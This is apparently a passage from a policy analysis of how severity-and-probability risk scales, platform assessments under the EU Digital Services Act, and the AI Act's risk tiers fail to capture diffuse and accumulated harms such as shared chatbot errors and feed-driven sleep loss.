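How people use AI seems to affect whether their work becomes less diverse as a group. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), participants wrote metaphors with different kinds of AI help. The metaphors became less diverse when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording.

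Testing one user at a time can miss this loss. Suppose ten students each write about three causes of a war, out of 20 that historians have proposed. If each student picks three at random, the class covers about 16 different causes. If all ten take the same three from an assistant, the class covers only three, even though each essay still discusses as many causes as before.

| Students using the assistant | Different causes the class discusses, on average |
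|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 |

The class loses no causes when the first student uses the assistant, because one set of three causes is as good as any other, but it loses 2.6 when the tenth student does. An experiment that gave the assistant to only one student per class would correctly find no harm.

Sameness isn't always bad. Everyone should give the same answer about who is pope, for example, and variety is valuable mainly when nobody yet knows the answer or several answers are good. The experiments concern essays, stories and metaphors, so they are only indirect evidence about the news. Suzgun and colleagues found some variety in news responses, since different chatbots cited quite different sources for the same questions.

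### Losing the grounds for trusting true reports

A reader can also lose knowledge without believing anything false. Suppose, using invented figures, that she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that police attacked a peaceful march, and then sees a genuine photograph of the attack. Photographs like this appear after 80 per cent of real attacks. When convincing fakes are hard to make, they appear in only 1 per cent of cases where no attack took place, so the photograph multiplies her odds by 80 and she becomes 90 per cent sure. If fakes become so easy to make that they appear in 20 per cent of such cases, the same photograph multiplies her odds by only 4, and she becomes only 31 per cent sure.

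She has reasoned correctly both times. The harm is that she can now learn much less from a true photograph, and a reviewer who checked the photograph would find nothing wrong with it.

AI answers can cause a similar loss when they attach errors to a reliable publisher's name. In one test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The EBU cites BBC research in which 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, though people may not react as they predict.

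Trust in news has fallen, but there is little reason to think chatbots are the main cause. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, trust stood at 37 per cent in 2026, the lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015. Only 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, up three points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). The survey also found that trust in most individual news brands was holding up.

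### Why individual harms don't give the total

Radiation specialists can add up small doses because, in their model, each person's risk depends only on that person's dose. The five friends don't meet this condition. Each has the same 10 per cent chance of error whether or not they share an assistant, so adding up individual errors gives the same total in both cases. Sharing an assistant changes how their errors are related, which doesn't appear in any one person's record.

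This doesn't make severity times probability useless. An analyst can apply the formula to possible states of a whole population instead of to individuals:

expected harm = *P*(state 1) × *H*(state 1) + *P*(state 2) × *H*(state 2) + …

A state might be "most voters in a district have the wrong polling date". *H* is the harm of that state as a whole, which doesn't have to be the sum of the harms to individual voters. If 2 per cent of voters have the wrong date, they lose their votes, but if 60 per cent do, the election may have to be rerun.

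One column of the military standard already grades environmental damage by how significant it is and whether it can be reversed, without counting the people affected. A column for shared knowledge could do the same. A wrong answer that a company fixes in a day would be reversible, while the closure of the only newspaper that covers a town's council might not be.

### What people would have read instead

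An AI answer harms a reader's knowledge only if it leaves her worse informed than she would otherwise have been. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant is wrong about 12 per cent of news questions. Of the people who use it, 60 per cent would otherwise have read a newspaper that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent would have relied on social media posts that are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Their average error rate without the assistant would be

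0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 30% = 15%

The assistant lowers the average error rate to 12 per cent, but the newspaper readers are now wrong more than twice as often as before. A study that grades only the assistant can't measure either effect. The EBU study graded only assistants, and Suzgun and colleagues say they couldn't test human readers on the same questions.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard that compared chatbots with search engines on false stories spread by foreign states. According to Abu-Fadel, the testers put 30 questions based on these stories to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7 per cent). On 18 of 120 search pages (15 per cent), the relevant links offered only false information. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more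 often than the ordinary links did. The sample is small and the two kinds of failure aren't quite the same, but the comparison is a useful corrective to studies that count only chatbots' errors.

Talking to a chatbot can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. When the chatbot argued against the theory, belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to change people's minds, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of ordinary use. A chatbot with other instructions might spread false beliefs just as effectively. Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that made AI more persuasive also made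 it less accurate.

The alternatives to AI may get worse as more people use it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and the EBU notes that the *Financial Times* has lost 25 to 30 per cent of its readers from search. Chatbots depend on this journalism. Abu-Fadel describes research in which models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76 per cent of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Fact-checkers may choose the more obvious falsehoods, which would explain some of the gap. But if chatbots take away the readers who pay for fact-checking, they could compare well with today's alternatives and still leave everyone worse informed in ten years.

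### What to measure before choosing a severity class

An analyst would first need to know what readers believe after using an assistant, because an error does no harm to someone who doesn't believe it. A trial could randomly assign people to get their news from an assistant or from their usual sources, then test them on true and false reports. The test should include both kinds because people who become suspicious of everything will reject more falsehoods without being any better informed. Suppose readers believe 80 per cent of true reports and 40 per cent of false ones at first, and 60 and 20 per cent afterwards. They believe half as many falsehoods, but they are no better at telling true from false, since the gap is still 40 points.

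The trial would also have to record which errors people made, to show whether assistant users shared the same errors more often than newspaper readers did. It would still miss effects that appear only when most people use an assistant, like the narrowing of the class discussion. Researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns to find those, as others compared colleges when Facebook arrived. They would need to follow local newspapers and fact-checkers as well as readers, probably for several years.

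Someone would then have to decide how bad each result was. Some false beliefs lead to losses that the existing classes cover, such as a missed medical treatment or a bad investment. The rest have no accepted unit of harm like the healthy year, and NewsBench's experts could barely agree on which claims were false, let alone how much each one mattered. An analyst who graded this harm as Negligible today would be treating a lack of measurement as evidence that the harm is small.

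## The Digital Services Act: how platforms scored their own systemic risks

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, has required the largest online platforms to assess many of the harms that engineering standards leave out, including damage to public debate and to users' mental health. Platforms must consider severity and probability, but the DSA doesn't provide a scale, so each company has designed its own and used it to score its own risks.

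### What Articles 34 and 35 require

These duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 of the law, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

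The assessment has to cover four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being

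The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but with a separate definition.

Article 34 can apply to a feed that works exactly as its designers intended, which the car standard would not cover. It also covers risks to people who don't use the platform, so a danger like the one Rohingya villagers faced would count if it arose inside the EU. Companies must examine how the design of their recommenders influences each risk. Under the law's preamble, they should also consider lawful material that contributes to a risk and any part that algorithmic amplification plays.

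The law keeps one severity threshold. The law covers any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on minors or public health, but consequences for an individual adult's well-being must be "serious". Losing ten minutes of sleep probably isn't serious for one adult. A company would find it harder to leave the same loss out of its risk assessment for a 14-year-old, and the total lost sleep across a country might count as an effect on public health.

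Article 34 mentions severity and probability only briefly. Recital 79, part of the preamble, suggests that companies could assess whether an impact might affect a large number of people, whether it might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The military standard's severity classes, by contrast, barely account for the number of people hurt. But the recital's criteria are only examples, and recitals don't create duties by themselves. The law also doesn't specify a unit of assessment, so "probability" could refer to one video, one user or a whole country.

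Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, with particular attention to how the measures affect fundamental rights. Companies must pay for an independent audit every year and publish their assessments. Unlike the military procedure, the law does not require a specific response to any score, so a platform that rates its own risk as Medium can decide whether that is acceptable.

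### From inherent to residual risk

Companies usually score each risk twice, once before any safeguards (inherent risk) and once after them (residual risk). Google (2025), for example, classifies and identifies risks, then assesses the inherent risk and its own "preparedness", and finally identifies mitigations and reports the results.

With numbers, the relationship would be simple:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − share of harm prevented)

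If a feature would harm 1,000 people a year without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 60 per cent of that harm, it still harms 400. The published reports mostly use words such as "Medium" instead of numbers, so a reader can't calculate from the scores before and after safeguards how much harm the company thinks it prevented.

TikTok's 2025 report illustrates the problem. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, traced its ratings for what the company calls Online Engagement Risks:

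| Step | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk | Medium-High |
| Residual risk | Medium |

One of these risks is "Concentrated Content", TikTok's name for repeated videos on a narrow theme. TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing such videos can harm people's well-being even when each one complies with its rules. The company therefore recognised an accumulated harm that inspecting single videos would miss.

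TikTok gave one set of ratings to the whole category, which covers sleep loss, excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, for adults and minors alike. A single severity grade and a single probability grade can't describe both sleep loss, which may be common and mild, and a fatal challenge, which is rare and catastrophic. If TikTok had halved the number of deaths from challenges while sleep loss got slightly worse, readers could not tell from the ratings.

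The evidence for the lower residual score is also poorly matched to the risk. TikTok's main safeguard against Concentrated Content is its "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. But Isola found that the evidence for the Medium rating included removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals don't show whether a teenager still sees five permitted videos about sadness in a row. TikTok could measure that by running the feed with and without dispersion and comparing how many similar videos people see, but it doesn't state in its report how much repetition it tolerates.

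In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 2023 to 2025 and found the same lack of detail. In the third year, TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as Medium. It listed the five rights it considered most relevant, but did not give the severity or likelihood for each one. The rating could mean that all five risks were moderate, or that the risk to free expression was high and the other four were low, which would call for different remedies.

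X puts critical and high residual risks in Tier 1, medium ones in Tier 2, and low or negligible ones in Tier 3. ECNL could find no published criteria for assigning risks to these tiers. X's treatment of child sexual abuse material shows why such criteria matter. In one report, X described the subject as a "highly adversarial area", but judged that its controls were managing the risk and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

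In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress and sexualise real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. None of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. A finer scale would not have corrected that omission, because assessors can only score the hazards they include.

### What the companies offered as evidence

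Some reports contain numbers, but these often describe a company's activity rather than its effect on users. TikTok treats its rate of proactive removals, those made before anyone complains, as a sign that moderation works. ECNL objects that the rate doesn't show how much illegal material TikTok missed or how many removals were mistakes.

X's figures are weaker still. Between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed against about 2 per cent of the labels with which X restricts a post's reach, and about 1 per cent of those appeals succeeded. X took this to mean that the labels were roughly 99 per cent accurate. For every 10,000 labelled posts, users made about 200 appeals and X reversed two labels. The success rate of appeals does not measure the accuracy of the other 9,800 labels, which users may not have noticed or bothered to contest. It also leaves out harmful posts that never received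 a label.

Appeals can also make moderation look worse than it is. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after 483,750 complaints, or 51 per cent. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints. ECNL criticises both companies for not discussing these error rates in their risk assessments. TikTok says its automated moderation is over 98 per cent accurate, which could be true even with that many reinstatements. If the company removed 100 million items and 2 per cent of those removals were mistakes, there would be 2 million mistakes, more than the 1.3 million items it reinstated.

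That would still be a lot of wrongly removed speech. Each removal is usually a minor annoyance to one person, so the total harm is easy to overlook in a severity table, as is the harm from a feed. Article 35 requires companies to consider such side effects of their safeguards, but ECNL found no rigorous analysis of them in any of the reports it examined.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's European assessments with evidence from American lawsuits over young people's health. The institute found significant gaps between how the companies described their safeguards in Europe and how effective those safeguards were according to internal documents. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose documents that help their case, so the court evidence may exaggerate the failures. Still, it suggests that the companies had information about effectiveness that would have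 made their public reports more useful.

### Cox on risk matrices

Even with good data, TikTok's and X's scores could rank risks in the wrong order. Both platforms combine a grade for severity with a grade for probability, as a risk matrix does. Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed mathematically in 2008 that a matrix can misrank risks even when every grade is correct. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains his argument in plain language.

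In this invented example, a company rates each risk by the chance that a user suffers the harm in a year, from 0 to 100 per cent, and by the days of health lost if it happens, from 0 to 100. It divides each scale at 50. A risk is Low if it is in the lower half of both scales, Medium if it is in the upper half of only one, and High if it is in the upper half of both.

| Risk | Chance | Days lost if it happens | Expected days lost | Rating |
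|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| B | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| C | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The company would deal with B and C before A, although A does four times as much expected harm as either.

In each row, the percentage and the number of days add up to 75. Whenever that is true, every risk rated Low is larger than every risk rated Medium, so the matrix gets all of those comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get about half right. Real risks won't follow such a neat rule, but Cox argues more generally that matrices do especially badly when probability falls as severity rises, and Eight to Late notes that this pattern is quite common. It is plausible for a social media platform, where lost sleep is frequent and mild and a death is rare. A harm of middling frequency and severity, such as a few weeks of depression, could end up like risk A.

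Cox also objects that matrices have poor resolution, because they give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. This affects residual scores in particular. Suppose Medium covers everything from 1 to 10 units of harm. A safeguard that cuts a risk from 9 units to 1.8 prevents 80 per cent of the harm but leaves the rating at Medium, while one that cuts it from 10.2 to 9.7 prevents about 5 per cent and lowers the rating to Medium. TikTok's step from Medium-High to Medium could therefore reflect either a large reduction in harm or a small one.

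Ratings also can't be added together. Nobody can say how many Low risks equal one Medium risk, so a company could split a harm into enough small categories that each one is rated Low.

Cox then set a modest requirement for a well-designed matrix, that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom one. Even this means that nothing in the lowest severity class can get the top rating, however likely it is. If that class starts at zero, it includes harms so slight that their expected total is almost nothing, and some risks with the bottom rating are bound to be larger. In the military matrix, negligible mishaps likewise never rate above Medium.

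So Cox's repair makes a matrix more consistent but no better at detecting diffuse harm. To detect such harm, an analyst has to measure severity across everyone affected, as recital 79 invites companies to do, so that a large total no longer falls into the lowest class. TikTok and X have published too few numbers for anyone to tell whether their matrices have ranked two risks wrongly.

### The case for matrices and open-ended terms

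People who use matrices can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. A matrix lets people with different expertise agree on a result in one meeting and present it in a form that managers understand. Few companies choose between randomly selected hazards, and a matrix will generally separate a very large risk from a tiny one. Clear definitions of each level also remove much of the ambiguity. For some of the DSA's risks, such as damage to civic discourse, nobody knows enough to justify an exact figure.

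These points support using a matrix to decide what to examine first, but they give less reason to accept a one-word score as evidence that a risk is under control. Cox also observed that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

A stronger defence of the law's vague terms is that they protect freedom of expression. If the Commission decided how much "negative effect on civic discourse" was too much, it would in practice be deciding which lawful political posts should reach fewer people. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, an academic article, therefore argues that public authorities should avoid setting substantive standards. It proposes a "virtuous loop" in which the Commission oversees the procedure and civil society groups make the standards more specific over time.

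In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin treats risk management under the law as an arena for political power. If she is right, a severity score depends partly on who could influence the assessment, and the loop will work only if outsiders have some influence.

Outside groups seem to have had little influence on the platforms' reports so far. The Act's preamble asks companies to test their assumptions with the groups most affected, but ECNL found that governments and law enforcement dominated X's consultations. TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a digital rights conference, without explaining what it learned there. None of the five platforms responded in its report to published research by Amnesty International and other groups. On elections and public debate, *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive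 change between the first and second rounds of reports.

The European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators work with the Commission, could help by comparing the companies' methods. Article 35 requires it to publish an annual report that identifies and assesses the most prominent risks and sets out best practices. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a paper from the Humboldt Institute in Germany, calls the Board's first report largely a "descriptive compilation" and questions its use of sources.

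The European Board for Digital Services (2026) released the second report in July, drawing on published assessments and audits for 23 platforms and two search engines. The Board identified addictive design as a prominent risk to minors, and listed generative AI and engagement-based recommenders among the factors that can worsen such risks. But it again declined to call any safeguard a "best" or even a "good" practice, and stressed that it was not judging whether anyone had complied with the law. It expects to identify best practices in later editions.

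The Commission could do more and still respect free expression. It could require every score to come with a unit of assessment, a definition of each level and the data behind it, while letting companies and their critics argue about which effects on public debate are harmful. This rule would apply equally to every political viewpoint.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has started to challenge the assessments themselves. These are its main cases so far:

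| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Transparency | €120 million fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | Temu | Assessment of illegal products | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" | Preliminary finding |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

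After a preliminary finding, the company can read the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

X's fine concerned transparency rather than its risk scores. The United States supports X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

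Temu, an online marketplace, was the first company fined for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The law firm Slaughter and May adds, in *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, that the Commission thought Temu had underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products and had not adequately assessed whether its recommenders could spread them.

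Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises," as quoted in Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026). Temu disagreed with the decision. In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan for a new assessment tailored to its platform, with "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

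The addictive design cases come closer to covering the harms severity scales tend to miss. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. These indicators would at least help identify a child who loses a little sleep every night. But they measure exposure, so the company would still need evidence of how much harm that exposure does, which is disputed for mental health.

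The European Commission made similar objections to Meta's assessments in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It also considered the companies' existing safeguards too weak, partly because users can easily dismiss the time management tools. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommenders "less engagement-oriented".

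Both companies reject the findings. TikTok called them "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). Meta said the Commission had not properly considered Meta's steps to protect teenagers (statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026, *European Commission issues preliminary finding*).

The companies may also have a legal argument. Slaughter and May (2026) note that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines addictive design, so the Commission has to rely on the general duties in Articles 34 and 35. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable". The Commission has a stronger case when it says that a company ignored relevant data than when it says which features the company must switch off. Telling a company which features to switch off comes close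 to the kind of substantive standard that defenders of the law's open-ended terms wanted it to avoid, although regulating autoplay raises fewer free speech concerns than regulating political posts.

In November the Commission turned to the repetition that TikTok had called Concentrated Content. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who interact with them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believed this was the first time any regulator had taken enforcement action against a major platform's engagement-based ranking. TikTok had identified some of the issues in its own assessments, but the Commission complained that the company had failed to analyse them properly or set up adequate safeguards.

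The case against Meta over scam advertisements deals most directly with severity and probability. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements produced billions of impressions in the EU, and Meta had not properly assessed the severity or probability of the risk. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. Here too, the probability grade depends on the unit of assessment, because any one viewing is very unlikely to cause a loss, but billions of viewings can still produce many victims.

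The Commission was still investigating Grok in early December. Vergnolle thinks the Commission should settle whether a platform can leave an integrated chatbot out of its assessment. After studying the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concluded that each version of Grok was either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34, so X should have assessed it. The duty to assess important features before launch may also have applied, because it is easy to foresee that people will misuse a tool that can undress anyone in a photograph.

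## The EU AI Act: which recommenders and generators count as risky

Grok also falls under a second EU law, the AI Act of 2024, which covers AI of every kind and starts from the engineers' idea of risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online guide to the law, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm here includes damage to fundamental rights and democracy as well as injury. A feed that made a country's politics more hostile could therefore pose a risk in principle, though the Act places few duties on feeds.

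### Grading by use

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful manipulation, social scoring | Nobody may sell or use them |
| High-risk | AI that keeps a medical device safe, software that screens job applicants | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and checks before sale |
| Transparency | Chatbots, image generators | Telling people they are dealing with AI, marking synthetic content |
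| Minimal | Spam filters, most recommenders | Nothing new |

Lawmakers assigned most uses of AI to a risk tier in advance, so companies don't usually have to calculate probability and severity themselves. Apart from AI in regulated products, a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and policing. Ranking posts and videos is not on the list. *Risk levels*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions and customer service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risks.

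The entry closest to a social media feed covers AI intended to influence an election or how people vote. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* discusses this entry and the Commission's draft guidelines on it. A feed designed to hold people's attention isn't intended to influence votes, even if it changes people's politics. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's ranking made some users' opinions more conservative, but this doesn't show that X intended the effect. Most harms from feeds are side effects, so a list based on intended use will tend to miss them.

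The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that targets job advertisements. Varshney and Alemzadeh used almost the same example to explain why recommenders are not a safety issue. EU lawmakers evidently thought access to work was important enough to regulate, even though one missed advertisement rarely ruins a career.

The Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk uses, but only within the eight existing areas, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. The criteria it must consider, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the intensity of the harm and its "ability to affect multiple persons". The Commission could perhaps add political recommenders under the area that covers democratic processes. None of the eight areas covers teenagers' sleep or mood, however many teenagers a feed affects.

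The transparency tier is more useful against epistemic harm. In the earlier example, a reader who saw a genuine photograph was only 31 per cent sure that police had attacked a march, because convincing fakes appeared in 20 per cent of cases without an attack. If marks on synthetic images let her dismiss three-quarters of the fakes, unmarked fakes would appear in only 5 per cent of cases without an attack, and she would be 64 per cent sure after seeing the same photograph. This assumes that the marks survive copying and that propagandists don't use tools that leave them out.

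### The entry Parliament wanted

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments that would have expanded the list of high-risk uses. They would have added the recommenders that very large social media platforms use to suggest other users' posts. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows Parliament's amendments alongside the other institutions' drafts.

Parliament also wanted to define "significant risk". Its definition, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, combined a risk's severity, intensity, probability and the duration of its effects with its ability to affect one person, several people or a particular group. Including duration would have helped to capture accumulated harm, and including effects on several people could have helped to capture diffuse harm. But the definition did not say how to weigh a long, mild effect against a short, grave one.

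The final law contains neither the entry nor the definition. Negotiators settled the text in private, and they most likely dropped the entry because the DSA already applied to the same platforms. The final preamble fits that explanation. Under *Recital 118* (ai-act-law.eu), AI inside a very large platform falls under the DSA's risk management rules, and the platform is presumed to have met the matching AI Act duties unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

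The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, strengthens this link. Its preamble calls the platforms' DSA assessments, safeguards and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing their AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new rule that makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems in very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office can still investigate breaches afterwards, but TikTok still writes and scores the first assessment of its own feed.

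There is a decent practical argument for this arrangement. Nannini (2025) points out in *From Categorical to Contextual* that the Act's high-risk duties may suit systems that make decisions about individuals, whereas recommenders mostly do harm through their collective effects. People can review a rejected job application, but not billions of rankings a day. They could still review the ranking weights, where human oversight of a feed would do the most good.

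Leaving feeds to the DSA also creates a gap. A video app with 30 million users in the EU is below the DSA's threshold of 45 million, and its feed isn't on the AI Act's list, so neither law requires the company to assess the feed's effects on society.

### Three readings of "combination"

The Act doesn't explain how to combine severity and probability. Gasiola and colleagues consider three readings.

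Under the first interpretation, risk is expected harm, the sum of probability times severity, and a system is high-risk if that sum exceeds some threshold. Gasiola and colleagues object that an extreme harm with a tiny probability could then count as a minimal risk, which few people would accept.

The second is a balancing analysis. It starts from expected harm, then considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the harm, and what regulation would cost companies and public authorities. For example, the Act generally prohibits software that reads emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion may be just as great.

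On the third reading, the order in which a regulator considers severity and probability matters. A regulator who starts with severity sets aside every system whose possible harm falls below some level, and estimates probabilities only for the rest. A regulator could also start with probability.

Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places has exceptions, but none depends on showing that harm is improbable. They argue that Annex III lists only uses that could do severe harm, and that probability is considered later, when a company claims an exemption. They also cite the idea that fundamental rights set moral limits, which a company can't cross just because it will rarely do so.

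This describes the bans and the high-risk list fairly well, though a politically negotiated list may not follow any one principle. It doesn't describe other parts of the law. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output however harmless the picture is, and the rules for the most powerful models depend partly on how many people a model reaches.

Measuring severity also requires a unit. When the Commission assessed the likely impact of the Act, it said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on them anyway. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully sent abroad. At that rate, compensating ten million people for the same intrusion would cost €4 billion, although the severity for each person would be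 unchanged.

### What severity-first screening does to a frequent harm

Suppose a regulator compares a hiring tool with a video feed. In this invented example, each user of the feed loses 0.001 healthy years, or just under nine hours, as in the earlier calculation.

| | Hiring tool | Video feed |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed per year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Chance of harm per person | 0.5% | 100% |
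| Healthy days lost by each person harmed | 200 | 0.365 |
| Expected days lost per person exposed | 1 | 0.365 |
| Total days lost | 1 million | 36.5 million |

If the regulator first excludes any harm of less than 30 days per person, it rules out the feed without having to estimate how common the feed's harm is. Yet the feed's total harm is more than 36 times the hiring tool's. If the regulator first excludes any harm with a probability below 10 per cent, it rules out the hiring tool and keeps the feed.

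Ranking the two systems by expected harm per person still puts the hiring tool above the feed, at 1 day against 0.365 days. The feed ranks first only by total harm. A regulator could keep severity as the first criterion and still recognize the feed's harm by grading the loss to the whole population, but the high-risk rules don't require this.

Scanlon would probably defend a regulator who starts with the most severe harms, because each rejected applicant has lost far more than any viewer. That justifies dealing with the hiring tool first, but not ignoring the feed altogether, since the regulator could require changes to both.

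### Risk hacking and the profiling rule

A company can also make a risk look smaller by collecting less data. Gasiola and colleagues count both this and picking a convenient interpretation as "risk hacking". If a company estimates probability only from observed frequency and has never recorded a case of a harm, it will put the probability at zero, and multiplying that by severity will give a risk of zero however severe the harm is.

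Suppose a company examines 10,000 sessions and finds no serious harm. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the company can't confidently rule that rate out. On a service with a billion sessions a day, it would mean 300,000 harmful sessions daily. A cautious analyst would use this upper limit instead of zero. The limit falls as the company examines more sessions, which would reward it for looking harder.

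Companies can use the exemption from the high-risk tier for risk hacking. The provider of a system on the high-risk list can decide that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it must register.

Most recommenders on the list can't use this exemption, because it never applies to a listed system that profiles people. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other personal aspects. Personalised recommenders nearly always do this.

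Nannini calls the result a "profiling paradox". A recommender that shows people jobs they would never have found gets the same classification as one that reinforces discriminatory hiring, because both profile people. Companies might respond by building less transparent systems that avoid profiling, or by showing everyone the same jobs. He proposes that courts consider how much a recommendation determines the outcome, how easily people can reverse it, how well they can understand it, and how much control they have.

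The paradox is narrower than his paper sometimes suggests. He describes the rule as covering every system in a listed area, but the text of Article 6, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, covers systems "referred to in Annex III", meaning the specific uses listed there. A music service can profile its listeners without becoming high-risk, and a university's course recommender isn't high-risk just because it is used in education.

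Nannini's test would also do little to address diffuse harm. A viewer can ignore or skip any one video, so a feed with good controls and clear explanations would probably get a low rating. He suggests elsewhere that courts could consider how many people a system affects, but this isn't one of his four factors. The rigid rule he criticises has one advantage over his test, because a company can't escape the rule by choosing a favourable probability.

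### Harm that accumulates

The Act's clearest reference to accumulated harm is in its bans. Article 5 prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's age, disability or poverty, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim as protecting people's ability to make their own decisions. The European Commission's *Recital 29* says such harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time".

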